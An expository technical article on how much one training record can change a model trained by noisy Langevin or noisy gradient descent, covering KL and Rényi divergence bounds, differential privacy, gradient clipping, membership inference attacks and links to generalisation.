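# Privacy leakage from noisy Langevin training: bounds on how much one training example changes the learned model

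## Training as a random draw, and what one record can change

Noisy Langevin training fits a machine-learning model by repeatedly updating its parameters using the gradient of the loss plus Gaussian noise. Because of the noise, two runs on the same data end at different parameters. The finished model is one draw from a probability distribution that depends on the training data. Privacy depends on how much that distribution shifts when one training record changes. If it barely shifts, nobody who sees the model can learn much about the record from it, however much they already know. The theory consists mostly of upper bounds on this shift, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence or the related Rényi divergences.

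Suppose a hospital trains a model on n cancer patients to predict who will respond to a drug, and then publishes it. If the model links a certain blood marker to a poor response, an outsider can infer that any patient with the marker is more likely to respond poorly, whether or not that patient's record was used in training. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, argued that no useful model can avoid inferences of this kind. Training can limit what the model reveals about the people in the data beyond what it implies about anyone in the population. The simplest example is membership, meaning whether someone's record was in the training data. Because the hospital used only cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that the person has cancer.

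Shokri and colleagues built the first attacks of this sort on machine-learning models. They trained "shadow models" on data they controlled to learn how a model's predictions differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. They then used those differences to attack a target model they could only query. They identified membership with over 70% accuracy on Texas hospital discharge records.

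Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a disclosure is a real threat only if the inference is unequivocal, which membership attacks rarely achieve, and cites work in which attacks on large models trained on broad data barely beat guessing. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on each of seven clinical datasets and measured the attack's success for each patient. Average success was close to guessing, but the attack was nearly perfect for a small group of patients. On a dermatology dataset, the share of patients in this group rose from none with a small network to about one in ten with a large vision transformer. A hospital that wants to reassure each of its patients therefore needs a bound that holds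 for every record.

### Why deterministic training gives no protection

Training usually means making the empirical risk small. This is the average loss over the records,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ),

where θ is the vector of parameters and ℓ(θ; xᵢ) measures how badly the model fits record xᵢ. Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with step size η. From a fixed starting point, a dataset leads to exactly one final θ, and changing a record will in general lead to a different one.

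*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers an attacker who knows every record except one and has narrowed that one down to two candidates. If training is deterministic, the attacker can run the algorithm on both versions of the dataset and check which result matches the published model, without any statistical inference. For some models the attacker does not even need the candidates. If the loss is ½‖θ − x‖², the minimiser is the mean of the records, so multiplying the published θ by n and subtracting the n − 1 known records gives the missing one exactly. The paper derives similar closed-form attacks on linear, ridge and logistic regression.

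An attacker who knows n − 1 of the n records is admittedly unrealistic. The analysis assumes one because a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone who knows less.

Ordinary neural-network training has some randomness in the initial parameters and the choice of mini-batches (the small random subsets of data used at each step), but it is not obvious that this protects privacy. In experiments on image classifiers, Balle and colleagues could reconstruct training images without knowing the mini-batches, although knowing the initial parameters made the reconstructions much better. The analyses that follow rely on noise with a known distribution, added deliberately during training.

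### Noisy gradient descent and Langevin diffusion

Noisy gradient descent adds a Gaussian vector to each update:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2ησ²) Z,

where Z has independent standard normal entries and σ is the noise level. Each parameter receives noise of variance 2ησ² per step. The factor η is there for a reason. Over a stretch of training time t, which takes t/η steps, the noise contributes a total variance of (t/η) · 2ησ² = 2σ²t, whatever the step size. So one can let η shrink, take proportionally more steps, and arrive at a sensible limit. That limit is Langevin diffusion,

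dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2σ²) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk.

The continuous version is easier to analyse because the probability density pₜ of the parameters at time t obeys a differential equation, the Fokker-Planck equation ∂pₜ/∂t = ∇·(pₜ∇L) + σ²Δpₜ. The gradient term moves probability toward lower loss, and the Laplacian term spreads it out. *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (Chourasia, Ye and Shokri, 2021) uses equations of this type to track how the divergence between two training runs grows. The divergence starts at zero because both runs draw their initial parameters from the same distribution.

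The meaning of σ differs between papers. Ryffel, Bach and Pointcheval (2022), in *Differential Privacy Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, keep the convention above in their mini-batch version. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add the noise to the gradient, so the noise is also multiplied by the step size. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, add the noise after multiplying the gradient by the step size. The last column below gives the value of σ under each convention for noise with standard deviation 0.004 per step at η = 0.02.

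| Source | Variance added per step | Equivalent σ² in the Langevin convention | σ for the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chourasia and colleagues | 2ησ² | σ² | 0.02 |
| Altschuler and Talwar | η²σ² | ησ²/2 | 0.2 |
| Chien and Li | σ² | σ²/(2η) | 0.004 |

Altschuler and Talwar describe these differences in a footnote, but they list the variance in Chourasia and colleagues as ησ², whereas the algorithm in that paper uses 2ησ². Bounds converted using the footnote will be off by a factor of two.

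### Measuring the change

Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if both have n records and they differ in exactly one. Some papers, including *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) and *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (2026), instead let one dataset have an extra record. The choice mostly affects constants.

Write p(θ) for the density of the output when training uses D, and p′(θ) for its density when training uses D′. The privacy loss at θ is

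log( p(θ) / p′(θ) ).

The privacy loss is the amount by which seeing θ should shift an observer's log-odds in favour of D over D′. It is random because θ is random, and *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) treats it as a random variable that can be positive or negative. A negative value means that the output is evidence for the wrong dataset.

The KL divergence is the average privacy loss when D is the true dataset:

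KL(p‖p′) = E over θ ∼ p of log( p(θ) / p′(θ) ).

The KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) gives a Bayesian interpretation of it as the expected change in the observer's log-odds, whatever odds they started from. KL(p‖p′) and KL(p′‖p) can differ, but a bound that holds for all neighbouring pairs covers both.

An average can look harmless while a few outputs are very revealing. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 gives more weight to those outputs:

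R_α(p‖p′) = (1/(α − 1)) log E over θ ∼ p′ of ( p(θ) / p′(θ) )^α.

The Rényi divergence of order α increases with α. It tends to the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and to the largest privacy loss that any output can produce as α goes to infinity. A bound at any order above 1 is therefore also a bound on KL. A bound on KL does not guarantee a bound at higher orders, and Mironov notes that KL can be finite when the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1.

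For example, suppose p and p′ are normal distributions with the same standard deviation s in every direction and means a distance Δ apart. Under p, the privacy loss is then normal with mean Δ²/(2s²) and standard deviation Δ/s. This mean is the KL divergence, and the Rényi divergence of order α is α times as large. If Δ is a tenth of s, the KL divergence is 0.005 nats, and a typical output shifts the log-odds by about 0.1 in either direction.

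The guarantee that organisations most often quote is (ε, δ)-differential privacy. An algorithm has it if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[output in E under D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output in E under D′] + δ.

Suppose a patient worries about some bad consequence of the published model that has probability p if they don't take part. Taking part can raise that probability to at most e^ε p + δ, where δ is small. With δ = 0, the condition is equivalent to a maximum privacy loss of ε. Gaussian noise cannot meet this condition, because the privacy loss in the example above is normally distributed and has no maximum. A positive δ allows the loss to exceed ε in the tail of that distribution.

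Mironov repeats the standard advice to take δ far below 1/n, because an algorithm that picked one of the n records at random and printed it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The same pair (ε, δ) can describe both an algorithm whose protection degrades gradually in rare cases and one that occasionally exposes a record outright. Rényi bounds distinguish these cases better, and they can be converted to (ε, δ) bounds. If the Rényi divergence at order α is at most r for every neighbouring pair, the algorithm satisfies (r + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-differential privacy for any δ between 0 and 1. For the two Gaussians with Δ/s = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this ε is smallest when α is about 49, where it is just under 0.5.

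All these definitions protect a single record, but a patient may have several. When Knolle and colleagues trained models with record-level differential privacy at ε = 1, some patients had attack scores above the maximum that the guarantee implies for one record. They expected this because many patients had contributed more than one record. Defining neighbouring datasets by patient solves this problem but requires more noise for the same ε.

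### Gradient sensitivity and clipping

To bound any of these divergences one has to know how hard a single record can push. At the same parameters θ, the n − 1 records that D and D′ share contribute identical gradients, so the two average gradients differ by

(1/n) ( ∇ℓ(θ; x) − ∇ℓ(θ; x′) ),

where x and x′ are the records that differ. The gradient sensitivity S/n is the greatest length this vector can have, over all θ and all neighbouring pairs. If no single record's gradient is ever longer than G, then S is at most 2G.

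Chourasia and colleagues use n = 5000, S = 4, η = 0.02 and σ = 0.02 in one of their numerical settings. With these values, swapping a record moves one update by at most ηS/n = 0.000016, while the noise in each parameter has standard deviation 0.004, which is 250 times as large. If both versions of the step start from the same θ, their outputs are Gaussian, and the formula above bounds the KL divergence between them by 0.000008 nats. Training takes many steps, and most of the theory concerns how these small amounts accumulate.

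Neural networks come with no such G. A mislabelled or very unusual record can produce a huge gradient, and there is no way to know in advance how huge. The fix in Abadi and colleagues' algorithm, DP-SGD, is to clip. Before averaging, the algorithm replaces each record's gradient g by

g / max(1, ‖g‖/C),

where C is a threshold that the developer picks. With C = 3, a gradient of length 2 stays as it is, and one of length 12 shrinks to a quarter of its size and keeps its direction. Every contribution now has length at most C, so replacing a record changes the average by at most 2C/n. (If neighbouring datasets differ by an added record, the sum of the clipped gradients changes by at most C, half as much.)

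Clipping each record's gradient before averaging limits one record's effect on the average to order 1/n. Many developers instead clip the averaged gradient to keep training stable, which Abadi and colleagues point out is usually enough when privacy is not the aim. This does not give the 1/n limit, because one record with an enormous gradient could still reverse the direction of the clipped average.

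Clipping also complicates the theory, because the average of clipped gradients is in general no longer the gradient of the empirical risk. A theorem about gradient descent on a convex loss may therefore not apply when gradients are clipped. Chien and Li's bound allows clipping for any smooth loss, but its better rates for convex losses require gradients no longer than the clipping threshold, in which case clipping has no effect.

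### What the attacker sees

The definitions above refer to the output of training, which is commonly taken to be either the whole path, meaning the parameters after every update, or only the last parameters. An attacker who sees the whole path is close to the position of a participant in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model and pass intermediate versions around. Papers call the setting where the attacker sees only the last parameters "hidden state". It applies when a hospital trains on its own machines and publishes one model. Ryffel and colleagues note that it also applies to parties who train by multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that keeps the model hidden from all of them until the end.

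In both settings the attacker knows the algorithm, the step size and the noise level. Abadi and colleagues also allow for an attacker who controls some or all of the other training records, which is realistic when the data are crowdsourced.

The data-processing inequality connects the two. If h is any function, possibly a random one, that does not itself depend on which of the two datasets was used, then applying it to both outputs cannot increase their divergence:

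R_α(h(p)‖h(p′)) ≤ R_α(p‖p′) for every α ≥ 1,

with α = 1 standing for KL. Let h be the function that takes a whole training path and keeps only its endpoint. Then the divergence between the two final models is at most the divergence between the two paths. For KL one can write down the gap exactly, by the chain rule:

KL(paths) = KL(final models) + average KL(earlier parameters, given the final ones).

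The last term is the extra evidence the earlier parameters would give someone who already has the final model. It is never negative. According to Chien and Li, the bound from the standard path analysis grows without limit as training continues, while the bound for the final model levels off under suitable assumptions.

The inequality also covers anything done to the model after training. Neither rounding the parameters to lower precision nor putting the model behind an interface that returns only predictions can increase the divergence. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) treats the rounding case explicitly. The bound for the final model does not cover intermediate checkpoints, so if the hospital also releases them, or someone steals them, it has to rely on the bound for the path.

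## What a small KL divergence denies an attacker

Suppose the hospital publishes its model, and an insurer wants to know whether the training data included a certain patient. The insurer has narrowed the dataset down to two candidates: D, which contains the patient's record, and D′, which has another record in its place. The published θ is a single draw from the density p if the hospital trained on D, or from p′ if it trained on D′. Membership inference then means deciding which of two known distributions produced θ, which is a standard problem in statistics.

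An attack amounts to choosing a set A of parameter vectors for which the insurer will answer "D". The true positive rate is p(A), the false positive rate is p′(A), and the membership advantage is the difference between them. Each point θ in A adds p(θ) − p′(θ) to the advantage, so the best A contains exactly the points where p is larger than p′. Its advantage is

TV(p, p′) = ½ ∫ |p(θ) − p′(θ)| dθ,

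the total variation distance between the two distributions. The privacy loss is positive on exactly this set, so the best attack is to compute the privacy loss and answer "D" whenever it is above zero. If the two datasets were equally likely beforehand, this attack is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. Borovykh, Kantas and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Risk for anisotropic Langevin dynamics using relative entropy bounds*, define the advantage in the same way for an attacker who sees the parameters of a Langevin diffusion at time t. (Some works, such as *On f-Divergences* (2018), write |P − Q| for twice this distance.)

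### Two bounds on the advantage

The total variation distance between two trained models is rarely something one can compute, and most of the theory bounds KL instead. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

To see why, note that the attacker's answer is a function of θ. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the answers under D and under D′ is at most KL(p‖p′). With a for the true positive rate and b for the false positive rate, this means

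a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL(p‖p′).

The left side is at least 2(a − b)². The gap between the two is zero when b = a, and its derivative in b is (b − a)(1/(b(1 − b)) − 4), which has the same sign as b − a because b(1 − b) is never more than ¼. The gap therefore grows as b moves away from a in either direction. So 2(a − b)² ≤ KL for every attack, including the best one. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this reduction to two outcomes to prove both Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which is

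TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

The second inequality also has a short direct proof. The area under the smaller of the two densities is 1 − TV, and the area under the larger is 1 + TV. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of ∫√(pp′) is at most the product of these areas, 1 − TV². This integral is also the average of e^(−loss/2) under p, where loss is the privacy loss, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least e^(−KL/2). Combining the two bounds gives e^(−KL) ≤ 1 − TV².

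The table compares the two bounds with the exact advantage when p and p′ are Gaussians with equal variance.

| KL (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle-Huber | Exact, two Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.683 |
| 5 | above 1 | 0.997 | 0.886 |

When KL is small, Pinsker's bound is about a quarter too high for Gaussians, which is good enough for most purposes. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that it becomes vacuous at a KL of 2. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound stays below 1 for any finite KL and is the tighter of the two above a KL of about 1.6, the threshold given in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). Because Pinsker's bound depends on the square root of KL, halving the limit it sets on the attacker's advantage requires a fourfold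 reduction in KL.

One can also ask how much information about membership θ carries. Let a fair coin decide between D and D′, and let m = (p + p′)/2 be the resulting distribution of θ. The mutual information between the coin and θ is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(p′‖m). KL is convex in its second argument, so KL(p‖m) ≤ ½KL(p‖p′), and likewise with the roles exchanged. Hence

information about membership ≤ ¼ ( KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p) ).

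An attacker needs log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information to be certain of the coin's outcome. If the KL divergence is 0.008 in both directions, θ carries at most 0.004 nats about the coin, or 0.6% of the amount needed. For Gaussians that are close together, the actual information is about half this bound.

### Rare exposures

These figures are averages over training runs, and a patient may care more about the unlucky run. The inequality in a and b gives a first idea of what an average can hide. Suppose the insurer acts only on strong evidence, accepting a false positive rate of 0.001. With a KL of 0.008, the inequality allows a true positive rate of up to 0.0072, about seven times the false positive rate. Two Gaussians with the same KL would allow only about 0.0015.

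Suppose, in a more extreme case, that training on D lands in some set E of parameters with probability 0.001, and that the privacy loss is 20 everywhere in E and constant outside it. Training on D′ then lands in E about twice in a trillion runs. The set E contributes 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 to the KL divergence, and the rest of the parameter space contributes about −0.001, for a total of about 0.019 nats. The best attacker's advantage is only 0.001. But if the published model falls in E, an insurer who started from even odds now has odds of almost 500 million to one that the patient's record is in the data.

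A low KL divergence can therefore allow near-certain exposure in one of every thousand runs. Differential privacy also permits complete exposure, but only with probability at most δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the example above needs an ε of almost 20. The Rényi divergence also reveals the exposure, since it is already 13.1 at order 2. A KL bound alone most directly gives (0, √(KL/2))-differential privacy, because the smallest possible δ at ε = 0 is the total variation distance. Reaching δ = 10⁻⁵ this way would require a KL divergence of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

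Conversely, differential privacy with δ = 0 bounds the KL divergence. The privacy loss never exceeds ε, so its average, the KL divergence, is also at most ε. Positive and negative losses also largely cancel, which makes the average smaller. Mironov proves that the KL divergence is at most 2ε² and notes that a longer argument lowers this bound to ε²/2. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound gives a KL divergence of at most 0.005.

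Once δ is positive, an (ε, δ) guarantee no longer bounds the KL divergence. The record-printing algorithm from the previous section, with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, has an infinite KL divergence because the patient's record can appear in the output under D but not under D′. More generally, the definition does not limit the privacy loss on an event of probability δ. If the loss there is v, the event contributes δv to the KL divergence, and v can be arbitrarily large. So neither a KL bound nor an (ε, δ) guarantee implies the other without further assumptions.

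### From a divergence to (ε, δ)

One way to get a useful (ε, δ) guarantee is to bound a Rényi divergence in place of KL and use the conversion from the previous section, ε = r + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), where r is the bound at order α. Mironov's proof starts from Hölder's inequality, which gives, for any set E of outputs,

p(E) ≤ ( e^r p′(E) )^((α − 1)/α).

If the right side is at most δ, then so is p(E), and the claim holds. If it is more than δ, it equals e^r p′(E) times (e^r p′(E))^(−1/α). The second factor is then less than δ^(−1/(α − 1)), so p(E) is at most e^ε p′(E) with the ε above.

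A patient can learn more from the inequality in the first step than from the resulting pair (ε, δ). If an output is impossible under D′, it is also impossible under D, so no output can prove membership with certainty. For a bound of 0.1 at order 10, Mironov reports that an event with probability 0.001 under one dataset has a probability between 0.00042 and 0.00218 under the other, and that a one-in-a-million event becomes at most 4.36 times as likely. The guarantee is weaker for rarer events, so a patient has to know roughly how likely the bad outcome was to begin with.

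Many Rényi bounds for noisy training, including the one by Ryffel and colleagues, are proportional to the order: r = ακ for some number κ, which is then also a bound on KL. The best choice of order is α = 1 + √(log(1/δ)/κ), and it gives

ε = κ + 2√(κ log(1/δ)).

With δ = 10⁻⁵, a κ of 0.008 gives an ε of about 0.61, and a κ of 0.5 gives 5.3. The KL values are the same as in the first two rows of the table, but here the higher-order Rényi divergences are also bounded, which allows a δ this small.

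The KL divergence is the mean of the privacy loss, so the alternative is to keep the KL bound and show separately that the loss is seldom far above its mean. If the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ under p, then (ε, δ)-differential privacy holds for that pair of datasets, because the outputs in E with a loss of at most ε have total probability at most e^ε p′(E) under p, and the others add at most δ.

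Borovykh and colleagues do this with two assumptions. The first is that p satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with some constant c > 0, meaning that

KL(q‖p) ≤ (1/(2c)) E over θ ∼ q of ‖∇log(q(θ)/p(θ))‖²

for every distribution q for which the right side makes sense. A Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction has c = 1/s². A larger c is a stronger condition. Distributions with heavy tails fail it altogether, and those with widely separated peaks satisfy it only with a very small c. The second assumption is that the privacy loss F(θ) = log(p(θ)/p′(θ)) is Lipschitz, so that its gradient is never longer than some Λ.

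To combine the two, take q to be p reweighted by e^(tF) for some t > 0. The gradient of log(q/p) is then t∇F, which has length at most tΛ, and the log-Sobolev inequality gives KL(q‖p) ≤ t²Λ²/(2c). Written out in terms of ψ(t) = log E[e^(tF)], with the expectation under p, this bounds the derivative of ψ(t)/t by Λ²/(2c). Integrating from zero gives

log E[e^(tF)] ≤ t·KL(p‖p′) + t²Λ²/(2c).

By Markov's inequality with the best t, the probability that F exceeds its mean by u or more is at most exp(−cu²/(2Λ²)). (Borovykh and colleagues state this with C = 2/c.) The guarantee that follows is

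ε = KL + Λ√(2 log(1/δ)/c).

The same inequality with t = α − 1 bounds the Rényi divergence of order α by KL + (α − 1)Λ²/(2c), so under the two assumptions a KL bound implies a Rényi bound at every order. *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling* (2017) uses this for Bayesian models whose output is a draw from the posterior. In these models, c can come from the prior. For example, in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling*, a prior with variance τ² gives c = 1/τ² regardless of the number of records.

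For the earlier pair of Gaussians a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the concentration argument gives the same ε as the Rényi conversion, just under 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The exact value is about 0.34, so both methods overstate the leakage. *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism* (2022) avoids this overstatement for densities proportional to e^(−F₁) and e^(−F₂). If F₁ and F₂ are μ-strongly convex (curved upward by at least μ in every direction) and the gradient of F₁ − F₂ has length at most G, telling the densities apart is no easier than telling apart two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by G/√μ.

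The concentration argument has an advantage over older methods when losses are unbounded. The exponential mechanism, a classical way to sample privately from a density that favours low loss, requires a limit on how much one record can change the loss itself. In *Differential Privacy Without Sensitivity*, Minami, Arai and colleagues (2016) removed this requirement for convex losses with bounded gradients. In a similar setting, *Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion* (2022) also derives the KL bound from the Lipschitz condition. The average of F is at least zero under p and at most zero under p′, so KL is at most the difference between the two averages. That difference is at most Λ times the average distance between a draw from p and a draw from p′, however the draws are paired.

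For training that stops after a finite time, the Lipschitz condition is the harder assumption to verify. Nobody has a general formula for p or p′, and limiting the difference between the training gradients does not directly limit the gradient of log(p/p′). Even two Gaussians violate the condition if their variances differ, because their log-ratio is then quadratic. Borovykh and colleagues describe both assumptions as standard and challenging to relax. For most networks, then, a KL bound gives the hospital a limit on average membership advantage, but a guarantee with a small δ requires a Rényi bound.

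### The assumed attacker and measured attacks

The insurer in these calculations knows every record except one, has both densities p and p′, and has unlimited computing power. A KL bound against this attacker also covers a less informed one. An attacker who is unsure about the other records has to compare two mixtures, one averaged over the possible datasets that contain the patient and one over those that don't. Because KL is jointly convex, the divergence between the mixtures is at most the average divergence between the densities for matching pairs of datasets. This assumes that the patient's presence carries no information about who else is in the data. If whole families enrol together, the matching datasets differ in several records, and the argument requires a bound for groups.

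In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to measure how well real attacks work in practice. Their attacker knows a pool of texts, a random half of which went into the target model's training data, and can train 128 reference models on other random halves. For each text, the attacker checks whether the target model's loss is more like that of the reference models that trained on the text or that of the ones that did not. This attack, called LiRA, in effect estimates the privacy loss from one number, the model's loss on the text, instead of from all the parameters.

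Hayes and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. For models trained for one pass over a dataset of the usually recommended size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 for a model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for one with 85 million. Repetition made the attack much stronger. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 for a model with 44 million parameters when it was trained for two passes over half the data, and reached 0.797 for one with 140 million parameters after ten passes.

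These results also limit how small a valid KL bound can be. If the advantage is at most v at every threshold, the AUC is at most ½ + v − v²/2. An AUC of 0.699 therefore requires an advantage of at least 0.22 at some threshold. If that figure is typical of training runs like this one, Pinsker's inequality implies a KL divergence of at least 0.10 nats for some pair of neighbouring datasets.

However, an attack can perform poorly even when the divergence is large. Hayes and colleagues' attacker lacks most of what the theory assumes an attacker has, and they trained their models without deliberately adding noise. If training were deterministic, the divergence would generally be infinite, yet an attack based on a single loss value could still do little better than guessing. Researchers who audit final-model bounds therefore try to build attackers much closer to the worst case.

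It is also unclear how the results carry over to the largest current models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that attacks on large language models are weak because these models train on more data for fewer passes, which leaves less of a trace of each text. Hayes and colleagues' experiments suggest that attack success depends more on the amount of data than on the number of parameters. Larger models were consistently easier to attack when the dataset was held at about 8.3 million texts, but there was no steady trend when the dataset grew along with the model.

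Texts also differed considerably in how easy they were to detect. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest on the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, where guessing would have found about 500. Longer texts tended to be easier to detect, as did those that the model processed late in training. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the model partly forgets the earlier ones. Detecting a text was much easier than recovering it. Even for the most extractable of the 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to continue the text correctly from its opening.

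Some recent attacks pool weak signals from many records to decide whether a whole dataset was used in training, without needing to identify individual texts. A KL bound for one record gives weaker protection as the number of records grows. If k records each shift the mean of a Gaussian by the same amount in the same direction, the KL increases by a factor of k². With k = 100, a KL of 0.008 becomes 80, which puts almost no limit on the attack's accuracy.

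### Average leakage and generalisation

A model that depends little on any one training record should perform about as well on new records as on its training records. For some training methods this connection is exact. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, draw the n training records and one replacement record independently from the same population, then average the KL divergence between the models trained before and after the swap. A training method satisfies their definition, on-average KL-privacy, if this average stays below a given limit. The definition averages over datasets, records and outputs, whereas differential privacy with δ = 0 takes the worst case over all three.

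Their theorem applies to Gibbs sampling, where the output is a draw from a density proportional to the exponential of minus a multiple of the loss. Langevin diffusion settles into a distribution of this kind if it runs long enough under suitable conditions, with density proportional to e^(−L(θ)/σ²). Replacing record x with x′ then changes the log-density at θ by (ℓ(θ; x) − ℓ(θ; x′))/(nσ²), plus a constant from the normalisation. The privacy loss is therefore (ℓ(θ; x′) − ℓ(θ; x))/(nσ²) plus a constant, and the constants cancel on average because both datasets come from the same population. What remains is the average loss on a new record minus the average loss on a training record, which is the generalisation gap:

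average KL = generalisation gap / (nσ²).

With n = 5000 and σ = 0.02, the gap is exactly twice the average KL. By the same cancellation, replacing k records multiplies the average KL by k, much less than the factor of k² above, because the effects of independently drawn records don't all point in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues compared their measure with differential privacy on two small problems, releasing a mean and fitting a one-dimensional regression. The average leakage was orders of magnitude below the worst-case ε. They argue that their measure is a practical one for a typical person's privacy when strange datasets make the worst case meaningless. But averaging over everyone would mostly hide the exposure of the dermatology patients whom Knolle and colleagues' attack identified almost perfectly.

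Outside Gibbs sampling, a small divergence still guarantees a small gap, but the converse can fail. Suppose the loss on each record lies between 0 and B. Swapping the names of a training record and a fresh one turns the gap into the difference between two neighbouring models' losses on the same record. On average, this difference is at most B times the total variation distance. If the KL bound holds for every neighbouring pair, the gap is therefore at most B√(KL/2). For example, a KL of 0.008 limits the gap to 0.063B.

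In *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to noisy gradient descent on mini-batches, without requiring the loss to be convex. They set σ = 1 and assume that no record's gradient is longer than G. If the noise is large enough relative to one record's effect on a batch, their bound on the Rényi divergence of order α is αG²t/n², where t is the sum of the step sizes and n is the size of the dataset. The resulting limit on the generalisation gap is proportional to BG√t/n, so it improves in proportion to the size of the dataset and worsens with the square root of training time.

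Wu and colleagues also ran membership attacks on networks trained with and without the noise. On a dataset of census records, ordinary training gave a gap of only 1.8 percentage points between training and test accuracy, yet the attack was right 99.9% of the time. Langevin noise lowered the attack's accuracy to 60.9% and barely changed the model's test accuracy, which went from 84.9% to 84.7%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, produced a smaller gap than the noise did (0.5 points against 1.0), but the attack was still right 89.1% of the time. Someone who checks only how well a model generalises could therefore miss a serious leak. On pathology images the noise helped much less, lowering the attack's accuracy from 64.6% to 62.0%.

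## Leakage when the whole training path is visible

An attacker who sees the parameters after every update, such as someone at another hospital that helps train the model, has much more information than the insurer, who saw only the published model. Yet the analysis is easier, because each update has a Gaussian distribution given the parameters just before it.

### Adding up Gaussian steps

Write g and g′ for the gradients of the average loss on D and D′ at the same parameters θ. One step of noisy gradient descent from θ leads to

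θ − ηg + √(2ησ²) Z under D, and θ − ηg′ + √(2ησ²) Z under D′.

These are two Gaussians with variance 2ησ² in every direction and means η‖g − g′‖ apart, so

KL(one step) = η²‖g − g′‖² / (4ησ²) = η‖g − g′‖² / (4σ²).

It may seem odd to start both steps from the same θ, since two separate runs would have drifted apart by then. But the attacker has only one path, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and asks how likely each update in it would be under D and under D′. The density of the path is the density of θ₀ times the densities of the updates, so the privacy loss is a sum with one term per step. The starting point contributes nothing if both runs draw it from the same distribution. Averaging the sum over paths from training on D gives

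KL(paths) = (η/(4σ²)) Σₖ E‖∇L_D(θₖ) − ∇L_D′(θₖ)‖²,

where L_D is the average loss on D. This is an equality, and it holds whether or not the gradient sensitivity is finite.

### The same calculation in continuous time

As the step size shrinks, the sum turns into an integral over training time:

KL(paths) = (1/(4σ²)) ∫₀ᵀ E‖∇L_D(θₜ) − ∇L_D′(θₜ)‖² dt.

To prove this directly one needs a density ratio between continuous paths, which Girsanov's theorem supplies. Let u be the difference ∇L_D′(θₜ) − ∇L_D(θₜ) between the two drifts. Along a path from training on D, the privacy loss is

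(1/√(2σ²)) ∫ u · dB + (1/(4σ²)) ∫ ‖u‖² dt.

The first integral averages to zero because each Brownian increment is independent of the path up to that point, so the KL divergence is the average of the second integral.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters*, give the identity with the constant 1/(2σ²) for the same noise √(2σ²)dB, but the constant should be 1/(4σ²). Girsanov's theorem, as stated in their appendix, gives half the squared drift difference divided by the noise variance, which is 2σ² per unit of time here. Their discrete version is off by the same factor because the proof takes the variance of a step to be σ², while the algorithm adds 2ησ². The upper bounds they derive from the identity still hold, but are twice as large as necessary.

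A loss that is linear in θ gives a simple check of the path formula. The gradients g and g′ under D and D′ are then constant, so training from a fixed starting point for a time T gives Gaussian parameters with variance 2σ²T. The two means are T‖g − g′‖ apart, and the KL divergence between the final models is T‖g − g′‖²/(4σ²), which matches the path formula. For this loss, seeing the earlier parameters therefore reveals nothing beyond what the final ones reveal. Any bound for the final model that levels off as T grows must rely on an assumption that excludes linear losses.

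### Noise, dataset size and training time

If the gradients on neighbouring datasets are never more than S/n apart, the identity gives the path bound

KL(paths) ≤ S²T / (4σ²n²).

In the running example, S = 4, n = 5000, σ = 0.02 and η = 0.02. A thousand steps take T = 20 units of training time, and the bound is 0.008 nats, a thousand times the single-step bound of 0.000008 nats.

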